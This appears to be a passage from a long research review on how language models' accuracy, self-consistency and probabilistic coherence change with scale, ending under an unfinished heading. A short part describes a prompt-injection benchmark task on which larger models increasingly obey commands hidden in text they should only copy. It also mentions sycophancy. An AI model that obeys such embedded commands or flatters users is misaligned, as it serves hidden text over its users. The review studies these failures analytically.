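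These results needn't conflict with the finding in *Safetywashing* that more capable models were more sycophantic, because agreeing with a user's preferred answer doesn't have to contradict anything the model knows, especially on a matter of opinion. Greater knowledge can help a model reject the claim that London is the capital of France without making it less inclined to side with the user on a question that has no agreed answer. None of the models in either experiment on false claims was close to the frontier, and the largest in the 2026 study had 30 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the pattern extends to today's leading models.

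## Finding tasks on which larger models do worse

Early large models did worse than small ones on TruthfulQA, which raised the question of how many other tasks show the same pattern. Ordinary benchmarks are a poor place to look, because their designers mostly choose tasks on which they expect larger models to improve. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that paid people to find tasks on which larger models do worse.

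### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Each entry had at least 300 short texts for a model to complete, usually by picking one of two answers, and a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on them. Someone who tries enough ideas on GPT-3 will eventually find one on which the larger versions happen to do worse, so the organisers also ran the entries on models from Anthropic and DeepMind that contestants couldn't test. Larger models would also do worse on any task with a reversed answer key, so crowd workers answered a sample of questions from each winning task. They agreed with the key at least 98% of the time.

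The contest drew 99 entries, and 11 won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers awarded no second or grand prizes, partly because many entries didn't show convincingly that the failure would matter in real use.

McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes for the 11 results. In some tasks, models rely on memorized text more than on the prompt. One of these, Memo Trap, asks models to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", and larger models are more likely to write "fonder" instead. In others, models do a similar but easier task, such as answering "A beagle is not a type of what?" as if the "not" were missing. In two tasks, the worked examples in the prompt are correct but misleading. The fourth proposed cause is that models imitate human mistakes, which McKenzie and colleagues also use to explain TruthfulQA.

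Only imitation clearly involves representing the world inaccurately. Another winning task, Redefine, tells the model that π now means 462 and asks for the first digit of π. A model that answers 3 is correct about the usual value of π but has failed to follow the instruction. Larger models may fail more often because they have learned the usual meaning better.

Modus Tollens is the only winning task in the imitation category. It asks whether "John doesn't have a pet" follows from "If John has a pet, then John has a dog" and "John doesn't have a dog". It does follow, but people often misjudge inferences of this form. However, the right answer to every question in the set is "Yes", and most models scored close to either 100% or 0%. A small model that always answered "Yes" would score 100% without any reasoning, so the drop in accuracy as models get larger is weak evidence that larger models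 reason worse.

### A bet judged by its outcome

Hindsight Neglect, one of the tasks with misleading examples, asks whether someone was right to play a game of chance. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. The expected value of the game, which is the average result over many plays, is

0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$47.00 + $0.30 = −$46.70.

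David made a bad decision and got lucky, so the right answer is no.

Ten solved examples come before this question, and in all of them the player wins if the expected value is positive and loses if it is negative. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5, an expected value of −$818.55, and he loses. In another, a player has a 30% chance of losing $5 and a 70% chance of winning $250, an expected value of $173.50, and he wins. A model could therefore get every example right by answering yes when the expected value is positive or by answering yes when the player won, but these two rules give different answers to the final question.

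The smallest models in each family scored about 50%, as if guessing. At around 10²² operations of training compute, accuracy fell below chance, presumably because the models had become good enough to pick up a rule from the examples and picked the simpler one. The wrong answer doesn't imply a false belief about David's odds, because the examples distracted the model from the question.

### Curves that turn upward

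If larger models do worse on a task because they have learned an easier one instead, even larger models might learn the intended task. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this with Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ten of the tasks.

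| Task | Tempting mistake | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive Algebra | Copy the last example's answer | 22 | 40 | 45 | 91 |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its outcome | 47 | 20 | 45 | 88 |
| Sig Figs | Round to decimal places instead of significant figures | 41 | 38 | 27 | 60 |
| Modus Tollens | Reject a valid inference | 100 | 0 | 58 | 76 |
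| Resisting Correction | Fix a typo in text to be copied exactly | 93 | 73 | 77 | 83 |
| Memo Trap | Finish a famous quotation as usual | 55 | 34 | 31 | 40 |
| NeQA | Ignore the word "not" | 44 | 46 | 29 | 40 |
| Redefine | Use a symbol's ordinary meaning | 72 | 65 | 57 | 44 |
| Into the Unknown | Choose information already given | 50 | 50 | 36 | 37 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Continue a pattern it should break | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

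Wei and colleagues classify six tasks as U-shaped, meaning that scores fall and then rise as models get larger, and Repetitive Algebra as improving throughout. Larger models still did worse on Redefine, Into the Unknown, Pattern Match Suppression and Prompt Injection. In Prompt Injection, the model has to repeat or capitalize sentences without obeying commands hidden in them.

Some of these curves are only loosely U-shaped. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the largest PaLM still did worse than the smallest on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA. It beat the smallest on only the first three tasks in the table. But the smallest model is a questionable baseline, since its 100% on Modus Tollens probably reflects a tendency to answer yes. The better evidence for the upward turn is that accuracy on Hindsight Neglect ended far above chance. GPT-4 later reached 100% on that task, after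 accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also did well on Into the Unknown, one of the four holdouts, but on Memo Trap it scored below every GPT-3 model.

The prompt also mattered a great deal. When Wei and colleagues put a single solved example before each question, the four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling no longer did. When the example also showed intermediate steps, the largest PaLM scored 89% on NeQA and 83% on Into the Unknown, but on Sig Figs, adding the steps cut its score from 73% to 33%.

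Performance can also improve with scale and then worsen. On Prompt Injection, the smallest models couldn't do the task, and performance improved up to about 10²¹ operations of training compute. It then got worse as models became good enough at following instructions to obey the hidden ones. So a trend among small models, whether up or down, is a poor guide to how larger models will perform.

### Irrelevant words in the prompt

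Most of the contest's tasks create a conflict between the prompt and something else the model has learned. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler effect called contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favor words that have already appeared in its prompt, whether or not they are relevant. For example, if "umbrella" appears before a question about the capital of France, the model may give "umbrella" a slightly higher probability as the answer than it otherwise would.

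They tested two families of models, Cerebras-GPT (111 million to 13 billion parameters) and Pythia (14 million to 12 billion). The largest models were four times as resistant to false claims in the prompt as the smallest, which fits the earlier evidence that larger models are less susceptible to them. But the largest models were also twice as prone to copying arbitrary words. Both tendencies changed smoothly with size in both families.

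The false claims test knowledge, because a model can reject a statement only if it conflicts with something the model has learned. Arbitrary words make no claim, so copying them shows distraction. Doubling the probability of an irrelevant word might also change few answers if that probability was tiny. So in this experiment, larger models did better on the part that tests their picture of the world.

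### Reasoning for longer

Models can also become more capable by writing out more reasoning before they answer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which this extra reasoning makes models do worse. In their simplest test, they tell the model something like "You have an apple and an orange", include up to five irrelevant probability statements or pieces of Python code, and ask how many fruits there are. The correct answer is always 2.

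Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distractions were mathematical and to about 80% when they were code. OpenAI's o3's accuracy was more stable, but when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle such as the birthday paradox, o3 tried to solve the puzzle instead. It did better when extra distractions made the resemblance harder to notice.

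Another test comes closer to showing that a model has a false picture of the world. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict 500 students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, while several other facts had little or no correlation. Without reasoning, Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Opus 4 evidently started with a better theory of what makes students do well and moved away from it as it reasoned. Showing it 8 or 16 real students with their grades largely prevented this.

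The third kind of test used logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from clues. The researchers had each model answer every puzzle five times and compared its shorter attempts with its longer ones. Every model was less accurate on its longer attempts. But a model may reason for longer because an attempt is already going wrong, so the extra reasoning may not cause the errors. When the researchers asked for a set amount of reasoning, the results were mixed. The counting results for Opus 4 are more convincing, since its accuracy fell with longer reasoning under both methods.

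More reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic benchmarks and very little on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. Failures from extra size therefore seem largely separate from failures from extra reasoning. Training may fix at least some of the reasoning failures. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), the accuracy of an untrained audio model collapsed as its reasoning got longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as right answers, accuracy rose with reasoning length, but it peaked at 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens.

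### How selection can create an inversion

Another way to search is to give many models an ordinary benchmark and pick out the questions on which the larger ones did worse. This will almost certainly turn up some questions, even if the larger models are better on all of them. Suppose three small models each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, three large models each have an 80% chance, and their errors are unrelated. If all six answer the same 1,000 questions, more small models than large ones will be right on about 215 of them.

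| Large models right | Chance | Small models right | Chance | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 1 or more | 97.3% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 2 or more | 78.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 38.4% | 3 | 34.3% | 13.2% |

The last column adds up to 21.5%, so the researcher will keep about 215 questions. On these, the small models score 92% and the large ones 53%, an inversion of about 40 points that is due entirely to luck. Real models tend to miss the same hard questions, so they would produce fewer lucky reversals, but still some.

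Researchers can avoid this by choosing the questions with one set of results and measuring the gap with another. If the chosen questions have something in common, such as a negation, the researcher can write new ones of the same kind. In the example, the large models would then be ahead again, 80% to 70%. If the questions have nothing obvious in common, the researcher can choose them using half of the models and score only the other half. If the questions really were harder for larger models, the held-out large models would do worse on them too. The Inverse Scaling Prize had both protections to some degree, since each entry was a method for making questions and the organisers tested it on models the contestant had never seen.

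Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters had a higher average score than models with 70 billion or more. The small models averaged 66.1% across those problems and the large ones 41.5%. The large models were ahead on 715 other problems. Hakim calculated the headline averages from the same answers used to select the 115 problems, so the small models were certain to score higher. Hakim also cites the fact that all 115 gaps favor the small models as a sign that the effect is systematic, but the problems were selected because they had such gaps.

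Hakim's second experiment is more informative. Seven models answered the 115 problems again with an instruction to be brief, such as using under 50 words for mathematics. The four larger models improved from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the three small ones fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. Selection could explain part of the larger models' gain, because the problems were chosen for those models' failures and any new prompt gives them another try. It can't easily explain all of the results, because regression to the mean should also have lowered the small models' scores by more than three points. Testing a neutral rewording of the prompt would have shown how much of the gain came from brevity.

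The large models also moved ahead of the small ones on two benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics) and the science part of MMLU, but these supplied only 13 and 11 of the problems. On BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, brevity didn't narrow the gap. Hakim chose the large models partly because they tended to ramble, and two of the four, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, are below the study's own cut-off for "large".

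A model that gets a problem right in 50 words and wrong in 200 doesn't lack the knowledge to solve it. Hakim read 100 of the large models' wrong answers and attributed between 41% and 82% of them, depending on the benchmark, to long but mistaken reasoning. Some of the others may be formatting failures, because a program had to find the final answer in each reply, which is harder when the reply is long.

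### Models that answer questions about images

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, searched in a similar way among vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They gave 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks to 19 models in four families. Within each family, they compared every pair of models on each of the benchmarks' question categories, and counted a case of inverse scaling when the smaller model got at least five more questions right. In one category, for example, the model has to find the missing piece of a picture. Of 150 such questions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL got 44 right that the 32-billion-parameter version got wrong, while the larger model got 11 right that the smaller one got wrong, so the smaller model was ahead by 33.

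The search found 375 cases of a larger model doing worse among 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. Many of these are probably luck. If two equally good models disagree on 26 questions, the smaller one will be at least five ahead about 16% of the time. After correcting for the number of comparisons, only 16 cases remained significant, compared with 2,478 in which the larger model was ahead. Some of the models counted as larger are also mixtures of experts that use fewer parameters per token than the smaller model in the pair.

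Saxena and colleagues then reran both models on all 375 cases, this time telling them to think step by step. The larger model's median deficit fell from 8 questions to 0. The smaller model was still ahead by at least five questions in 96 cases, about a quarter, and the larger model was now ahead by at least five in 101. Because the cases had been selected on the first results, the gap was bound to shrink somewhat, so the fall to 0 doesn't show that reasoning fixed the larger model's errors. The smaller model also became less accurate in 251 of the cases. The 96 cases are stronger evidence of real inversions because the smaller model stayed ahead under a different prompt, although luck can still explain some of them.

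Format doesn't explain most of these failures. Three of the researchers checked 127 of the errors, judged 84% to be real mistakes, and attributed the rest to ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys. Almost half of the cases on two visual perception benchmarks persisted, compared with only 8 of 105 on the main set of university-level questions. In one category that persisted, which asks which way a camera moved between two frames of a video, larger models did worse in all four model families.

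A model that gets the direction wrong has a false picture of that scene, though not of how the world works in general. Such errors are also rarely due to size alone. In the three families with more than two models, the smallest model was at least five questions ahead of the largest in only 9 of 666 comparisons. The exception is Molmo 2, which has only two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The smaller one was at least five questions ahead in 20 of 222 comparisons.

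## Testing whether a model's answers agree with one another

Researchers commonly check a model's answers for contradictions in four ways. A model should give the same answer when someone rewords a question, and opposite answers to a statement and its negation. If it accepts some premises, it should accept what follows from them. It should also be able to recall a fact in both directions, so if it can give an animal's scientific name, it should be able to identify the animal from that name.

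Suppose a model gives these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Is the aardvark a mammal? | Yes |
| 2. Do aardvarks belong to the mammals? | Yes |
| 3. Is it true that the aardvark is not a mammal? | Yes |
| 4. Do all mammals have a backbone? | Yes |
| 5. Does the aardvark have a backbone? | No |
| 6. What is the aardvark's scientific name? | *Orycteropus afer* |
| 7. Which animal is *Orycteropus afer*? | The pangolin |

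The model passes the rewording check, since answers 1 and 2 agree, but fails the others. Answer 3 contradicts answer 1. Answers 1 and 4 imply that the aardvark has a backbone, which answer 5 denies. The model also can't identify the aardvark from its scientific name.

If the model had answered "no" to the first two questions, it would have passed the rewording and negation checks while being wrong about aardvarks. It would also have passed the entailment check whatever it answered about backbones, because it never accepted the premise that the aardvark is a mammal.

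### Rewording the question

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had GPT-4.1 mini reword questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and two sets of mathematics problems. They discarded rewordings that were too close to the original or changed its meaning, and gave the remaining versions, including the originals, to 13 models. They turned off random sampling so that only the wording could change the reply. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the grade for the original wording differs from the most common grade across the rewordings. The table shows this rate, in percent, for the Qwen 3 family.

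| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1 | 21.9 | 17.7 | 23.3 | 18.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 11.9 | 17.1 |
| 4 billion | 20.3 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 13.1 |
| 8 billion | 16.3 | 15.7 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 11.3 |
| 14 billion | 16.3 | 11.7 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 15.0 | 13.7 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 9.7 |

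The average rate of disagreement between answers roughly halved as the models got larger, although it stopped improving at 14 billion parameters. Letting the models write out their reasoning also improved agreement.

Much of this gain comes from accuracy. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 63% in the smallest model to 94% in the largest, and a model that is nearly always right can't disagree with itself often. On SimpleQA, where no Qwen 3 model got more than 5% right, the improvement is much smaller, and the smallest model has the lowest mismatch rate because it got everything wrong. Llama 3.1 8B had an even lower rate there, 2.6%, because it declined about 95% of the questions. Faghih and colleagues also compare grades rather than answers on the factual tests, so a model that names a different wrong city each time counts as agreeing with itself.

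The researchers infer from the mismatches that models often know more than they show, since many questions that a model got wrong had at least one rewording that it got right. But extra tries also help a model that is guessing. If it had a 10% chance of success on each of six wordings, and its guesses were independent, it would get at least one right 47% of the time. Another test found some hidden knowledge to recover, but not much. When the researchers had models write their own rewordings before answering a set of SimpleQA questions, Qwen3-8B's right answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, but its wrong answers rose from 48% to 76% because it declined to answer less often. GPT-4.1 gained 2.4 points in right answers with almost no extra errors.

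The best evidence on today's leading models comes from a test of very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts, grouped in families of four closely related versions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but the five averaged 86% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. The best of them scored 92.4% and was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

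Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would give four right answers in a row only 89% of the time. The questions were also ones that at least one of five earlier models had failed, so the scores understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

A group of 12 leading and cheaper models differed far more in reliability than in best-case performance. Every model solved at least 98.5% of the families when one success in several tries was enough, but scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% when the models had to be right consistently.

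### Negation and entailment

Larger models did worse on a test of entailment in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave base models the start of a sentence, such as "A golden retriever is a", and read off the probabilities of "dog" and "mammal" as the next word. Even a good word may get a small probability when many words could sensibly come next, so the researchers adjusted each probability to estimate how likely the word is to be a plausible continuation.

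They then calculated how well these estimates fit a logical rule. The forward implication rule is that if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal. The transitivity rule adds the premise that every dog is a mammal. The negation rule is that a word should fit exactly one of "is a" and "is not a". A model passes an example if its estimates fit the rule better than those of a model that gives every word an even chance of being plausible. The table shows the percentage of examples that the smallest and largest models in each family passed.

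| Model | Forward implication | Transitivity | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 79.7 | 81.0 | 18.5 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 45.2 | 40.4 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 68.7 | 52.7 | 23.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 50.0 | 35.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 82.8 | 76.4 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 64.1 | 56.4 | 20.9 |

The arithmetic of the rule explains much of these falls. A model breaks "if dog, then mammal" only by accepting "dog" and rejecting "mammal". If its estimates for the two words are *p* and *q*, the chance of a violation is *p*(1 − *q*). The baseline estimates 0.5 for each word, which gives a violation chance of 0.25, and a model passes if it stays below that. Suppose a small model has 0.2 for "dog" and 0.4 for "mammal". It passes with a violation chance of 0.12. A larger model with 0.9 for "dog" and 0.6 for "mammal" has a violation chance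 of 0.36 and fails, even though its estimates for both true statements are higher.

Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern. On average, the smallest model's estimate for the conclusion was 0.17 higher than its estimate for the premise, while the largest model's was 0.24 lower. People who describe a golden retriever probably call it a dog far more often than a mammal, so a model that predicts text better should assign "dog" a higher probability. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

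The negation scores are harder to excuse. They are near 20% at every size, so in about four out of five examples, a model's estimates for a word with and without "not" were both high or both low.

In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that said yes to two premises, such as that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird, also said that blackbirds have wings. They counted only cases in which a model accepted both premises, so that it couldn't pass by rejecting one. The models they tested are now old. Larger models were somewhat more coherent within the Claude and Mistral families, but the lightweight Claude Instant 1.2 was the most coherent overall, and there was no clear trend across developers.

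### Whether a belief survives the company of others

A model can support two claims equally when each is considered alone, and the claims can still differ in how easily other claims unsettle them. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its support for "Oslo is in Norway" less stable.

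To measure the difference, the researchers trained a probe that uses a model's internal activity to sort statements into true, false and neither. Each statement marked true counts as a belief. They then put each other statement that the probe had not marked as false in front of the belief, as in "Given that Surat is in India, Oslo is in Norway". The belief's stability is the share of these statements that leave its probability above a threshold. A belief that stays above the threshold for 45 of 50 statements has a stability of 0.9.

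The tests covered 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words. Some of the smallest models had less stable beliefs about medicines than larger models from the same family, but stability was not consistently related to parameter count or number of layers.

For each model and subject, the threshold is the lowest probability among all the statements that count as beliefs, so a single barely held belief can lower it for all the others. This makes scores hard to compare between models and could hide a trend. Comparisons within a model look sounder. When a simulated user disagreed three times in a row, the less stable of two equally probable beliefs moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, although the effect was clearly above zero in only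 11.

As models get larger, agreement across rewordings improves, entailment scores fall, and stability shows no steady trend. One family of models could easily show all three patterns, because the studies measured different things. Faghih and colleagues graded replies, and correct replies automatically agree with one another. Richardson and colleagues scored the next-word probabilities of base models. A base model can satisfy an "if" rule by not committing to the premise, so its score can fall as it learns more premises. Dies and colleagues measured how far a mostly unrelated statement moves a belief relative to the model's own threshold, and knowing more facts needn't change that. The rewording result is the most relevant to what users will encounter, but it adds the least to what accuracy scores already show.

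### Facts stored in one direction

The aardvark model's last failure is called the reversal curse, a term from a 2023 paper by Berglund, Tong and colleagues on models that learn "A is B" but fail to learn "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this shorthand is a little misleading, because "B is A" doesn't always follow. For example, not every mammal is an aardvark. A fair test also reverses the relation, for example from "is the parent of" to "is the child of".

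Next-token training helps explain the failure. The sentence "The aardvark's scientific name is *Orycteropus afer*" trains a model to produce the Latin name after the word "aardvark", but not to produce "aardvark" after the Latin name. Training a model to restore words hidden anywhere in a sentence gives it practice in both directions, and it reduces the problem.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked at what such training changes inside a model. Reversal worked only if the training made the model predict the name at the start of the fact. Even then, the internal evidence suggested that the model stored the forward and reverse versions separately, with little sign of a shared representation. If that holds generally, a model can pass the reversal check by learning each fact twice, so its answers would agree even though its knowledge was no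 better connected.

### Combining two known facts

Answering "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" requires knowing that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. A model that can write out its steps writes "86" and then needs only the second fact. Researchers test latent recall by requiring an immediate answer, so the network has to find 86 in its earlier layers and use it in later ones. Models often fail such questions even when they can recall each fact separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that even when the network finds the intermediate fact, its later layers often don't use it.

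The Tesla question comes from *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post from around the start of 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of such two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact ones, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. These figures are roughly what we would expect if each model succeeded at each extra step at a fixed rate, since 0.60² is 0.36 and 0.31² is 0.10. Opus 4 also did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so a newer and generally more capable model can be worse at this.

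Shortcuts can easily inflate scores of this kind. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" just because her name often appears near the country's. They therefore excluded questions if the answer might have appeared in training text together with the name in the question.

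Invented facts rule out such shortcuts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models trained on invented facts, including GPT-4o, could not combine two of them. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, so the difficulty seems to depend partly on how a model learned the facts.

Small models struggle even when the facts they need are in the prompt. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu gave base models three people's birth years, followed by three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of those other people. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The best models, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% from memory is therefore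 a real advance, though models acquire the skill late and unevenly.

### Random and systematic errors

If a model gives different answers to the same question, its errors are at least partly random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the random part in *The Hot Mess of AI* by having models answer each question at least 30 times. They split the total error into a systematic part, the error of the model's average answer, and a random part, the error from variation around that average.

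Suppose a model picks the right option in six tries out of ten and the same wrong option in the other four. If the error on each try is the sum of the squared gaps between the model's choice and the correct one, a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the average error is 0.8. The model's average answer puts 0.6 on the right option and 0.4 on the wrong one, so the systematic part of the error is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The remaining 0.48, or 60% of the total, is random. A better model that is right nine times out of ten has a total error of 0.2, of which 0.02 is systematic and 0.18 is random. Its random error is smaller, but makes up a larger share of the total, 90%.

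Hägele and colleagues measure what they call incoherence, the share of a model's error that is random rather than systematic. In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, incoherence fell with size on easy exam questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though that trend is noisy. Total error fell with size at every difficulty, and on the hardest questions systematic error fell faster than random error. The larger models' average answers were therefore closer to the truth, but their individual answers still varied.

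The random share also grew with the length of a model's reasoning. Longer attempts at a question were much less consistent than shorter attempts at the same question, although about equally accurate.

Random errors are better for users than systematic ones because averaging repeated answers can reduce them. When the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the random part of the error shrank in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the systematic part did not change. A systematic error is also much closer to a false picture of the world. But averaging can't help an agent that has already deleted a file, so random errors matter more as models do longer tasks.

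### Whether there is a belief to test

Ward and colleagues treat belief as a matter of behaviour. On the account they adopt from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly, so it can have beliefs about some subjects and not others. This is their reply to the objection that a model whose answers change with the wording has no single belief that could be accurate or inaccurate. They admit that a different definition of belief could lead to a different conclusion.

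Another reply is that people are inconsistent too. In a survey that Hägele and colleagues report, one group of people ranked AI models, well-known humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence, and this held among the humans as well. These are only opinions, but they make it hard to insist that having beliefs requires perfect consistency. They don't show that models are as consistent as people. We credit people with beliefs because much of what they say stays consistent, so the comparison supports attributing beliefs only to models whose answers do the same.

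Models vary a great deal in how consistently they answer. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly asked eight models about 119 positions on worldview questions. On average, a model disagreed with itself 13% of the time and with other models 22% of the time. Claude Opus 5 disagreed with itself only 5% of the time, so it makes sense to ask what its view is. DeepSeek V4 Flash disagreed with itself 21% of the time, almost as often as different models disagreed with each other on average, so it has much less of a consistent view.

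The objection therefore applies to individual questions, and the MASK benchmark already treats it that way. But leaving out the questions a model answers inconsistently can overstate a weak model's accuracy as well as its honesty. If a weak model answers 20 easy questions out of 100 consistently and gets 19 of them right, its beliefs are 95% accurate. A stronger model that answers 90 consistently and gets 81 right scores 90%, although it has more than four times as many true beliefs.

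## Testing whether a model's probabilities obey the laws of probability

A model's stated probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes could produce all of them. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and, in another conversation, a 50% chance of a dry day. Either estimate could be reasonable alone, but together they are incoherent because they add up to 110%. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the correct answers, as long as they know how the questions are logically related, so they can test forecasts about 2040 today.

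### Betting against a model's probabilities

In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected coherence to betting. Suppose a forecaster will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, at a price equal to the probability they state for that event. A forecaster with the probabilities above would pay 60 cents for a ticket on rain and 50 cents for one on a dry day. Exactly one of the tickets pays out, so they spend $1.10 to get $1 back and lose 10 cents whether or not it rains. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that wins whatever happens. According to de Finetti's theorem, a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

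The first half of the theorem follows from averages. If all the prices come from one distribution, each ticket costs exactly its average payout under that distribution. Any combination of bets then has an average profit of zero, so it can't make a profit in every case. The other half follows from geometry. The coherent lists of probabilities form a convex shape with flat sides, and any incoherent list lies beyond at least one of those sides. The equation of that side gives stakes that make a profit in every case.

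Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a measure of how incoherent a model is, which they call arbitrage profit:

profit = max over *b* of [ min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ (*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for event *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the stake on that event, which is negative for a bet against it. *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the largest that profit can be for any choice of stakes. The stakes can total at most 1, since otherwise the bettor could multiply any sure profit without limit.

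In one case, a model put the chance of a small fall in a stock's price the next day at 0.4000, the chance of a small rise at 0.3833, and the chance of one or the other at 0.8167, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. At these prices, a bettor can buy a ticket on each of the two outcomes for 0.2611 in total and sell a ticket on "one or the other" for 0.2722, where each ticket pays a third of a unit if it wins. If the change is small, one of the bought tickets wins and covers the payout on the one sold. If the change is large, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps 0.0111.

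The profit also equals the size of the smallest correction that would make the probabilities coherent, where size means the largest change to any one probability. In the example, raising each part by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by the same amount makes them coherent. A profit of 0.2 would mean that some probability has to move by at least 20 percentage points.

### Fifteen models on the stock market

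Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next trading day's return. They split the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, such as "the return is in the lowest range" and "the return is not in the lowest range". They asked each question in a separate session and repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

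The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model OpenAI released in August 2025, with an average profit of 0.002. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, with 0.199, about a hundred times as much. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The coherence and accuracy rankings were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy.

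The narrow spread in accuracy probably reflects the stock market more than the models. If standardized daily returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only the shape of the curve would get a Brier score of about 0.205 on these 14 events, close to the middle of the models' range. Little else helps predict tomorrow's return, so knowing more about the world would improve the score by almost nothing. The 0.91 correlation therefore links large differences in coherence to tiny differences in accuracy, and incoherence may directly cause some of the latter because it worsens a Brier score.

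### What makes answers less coherent

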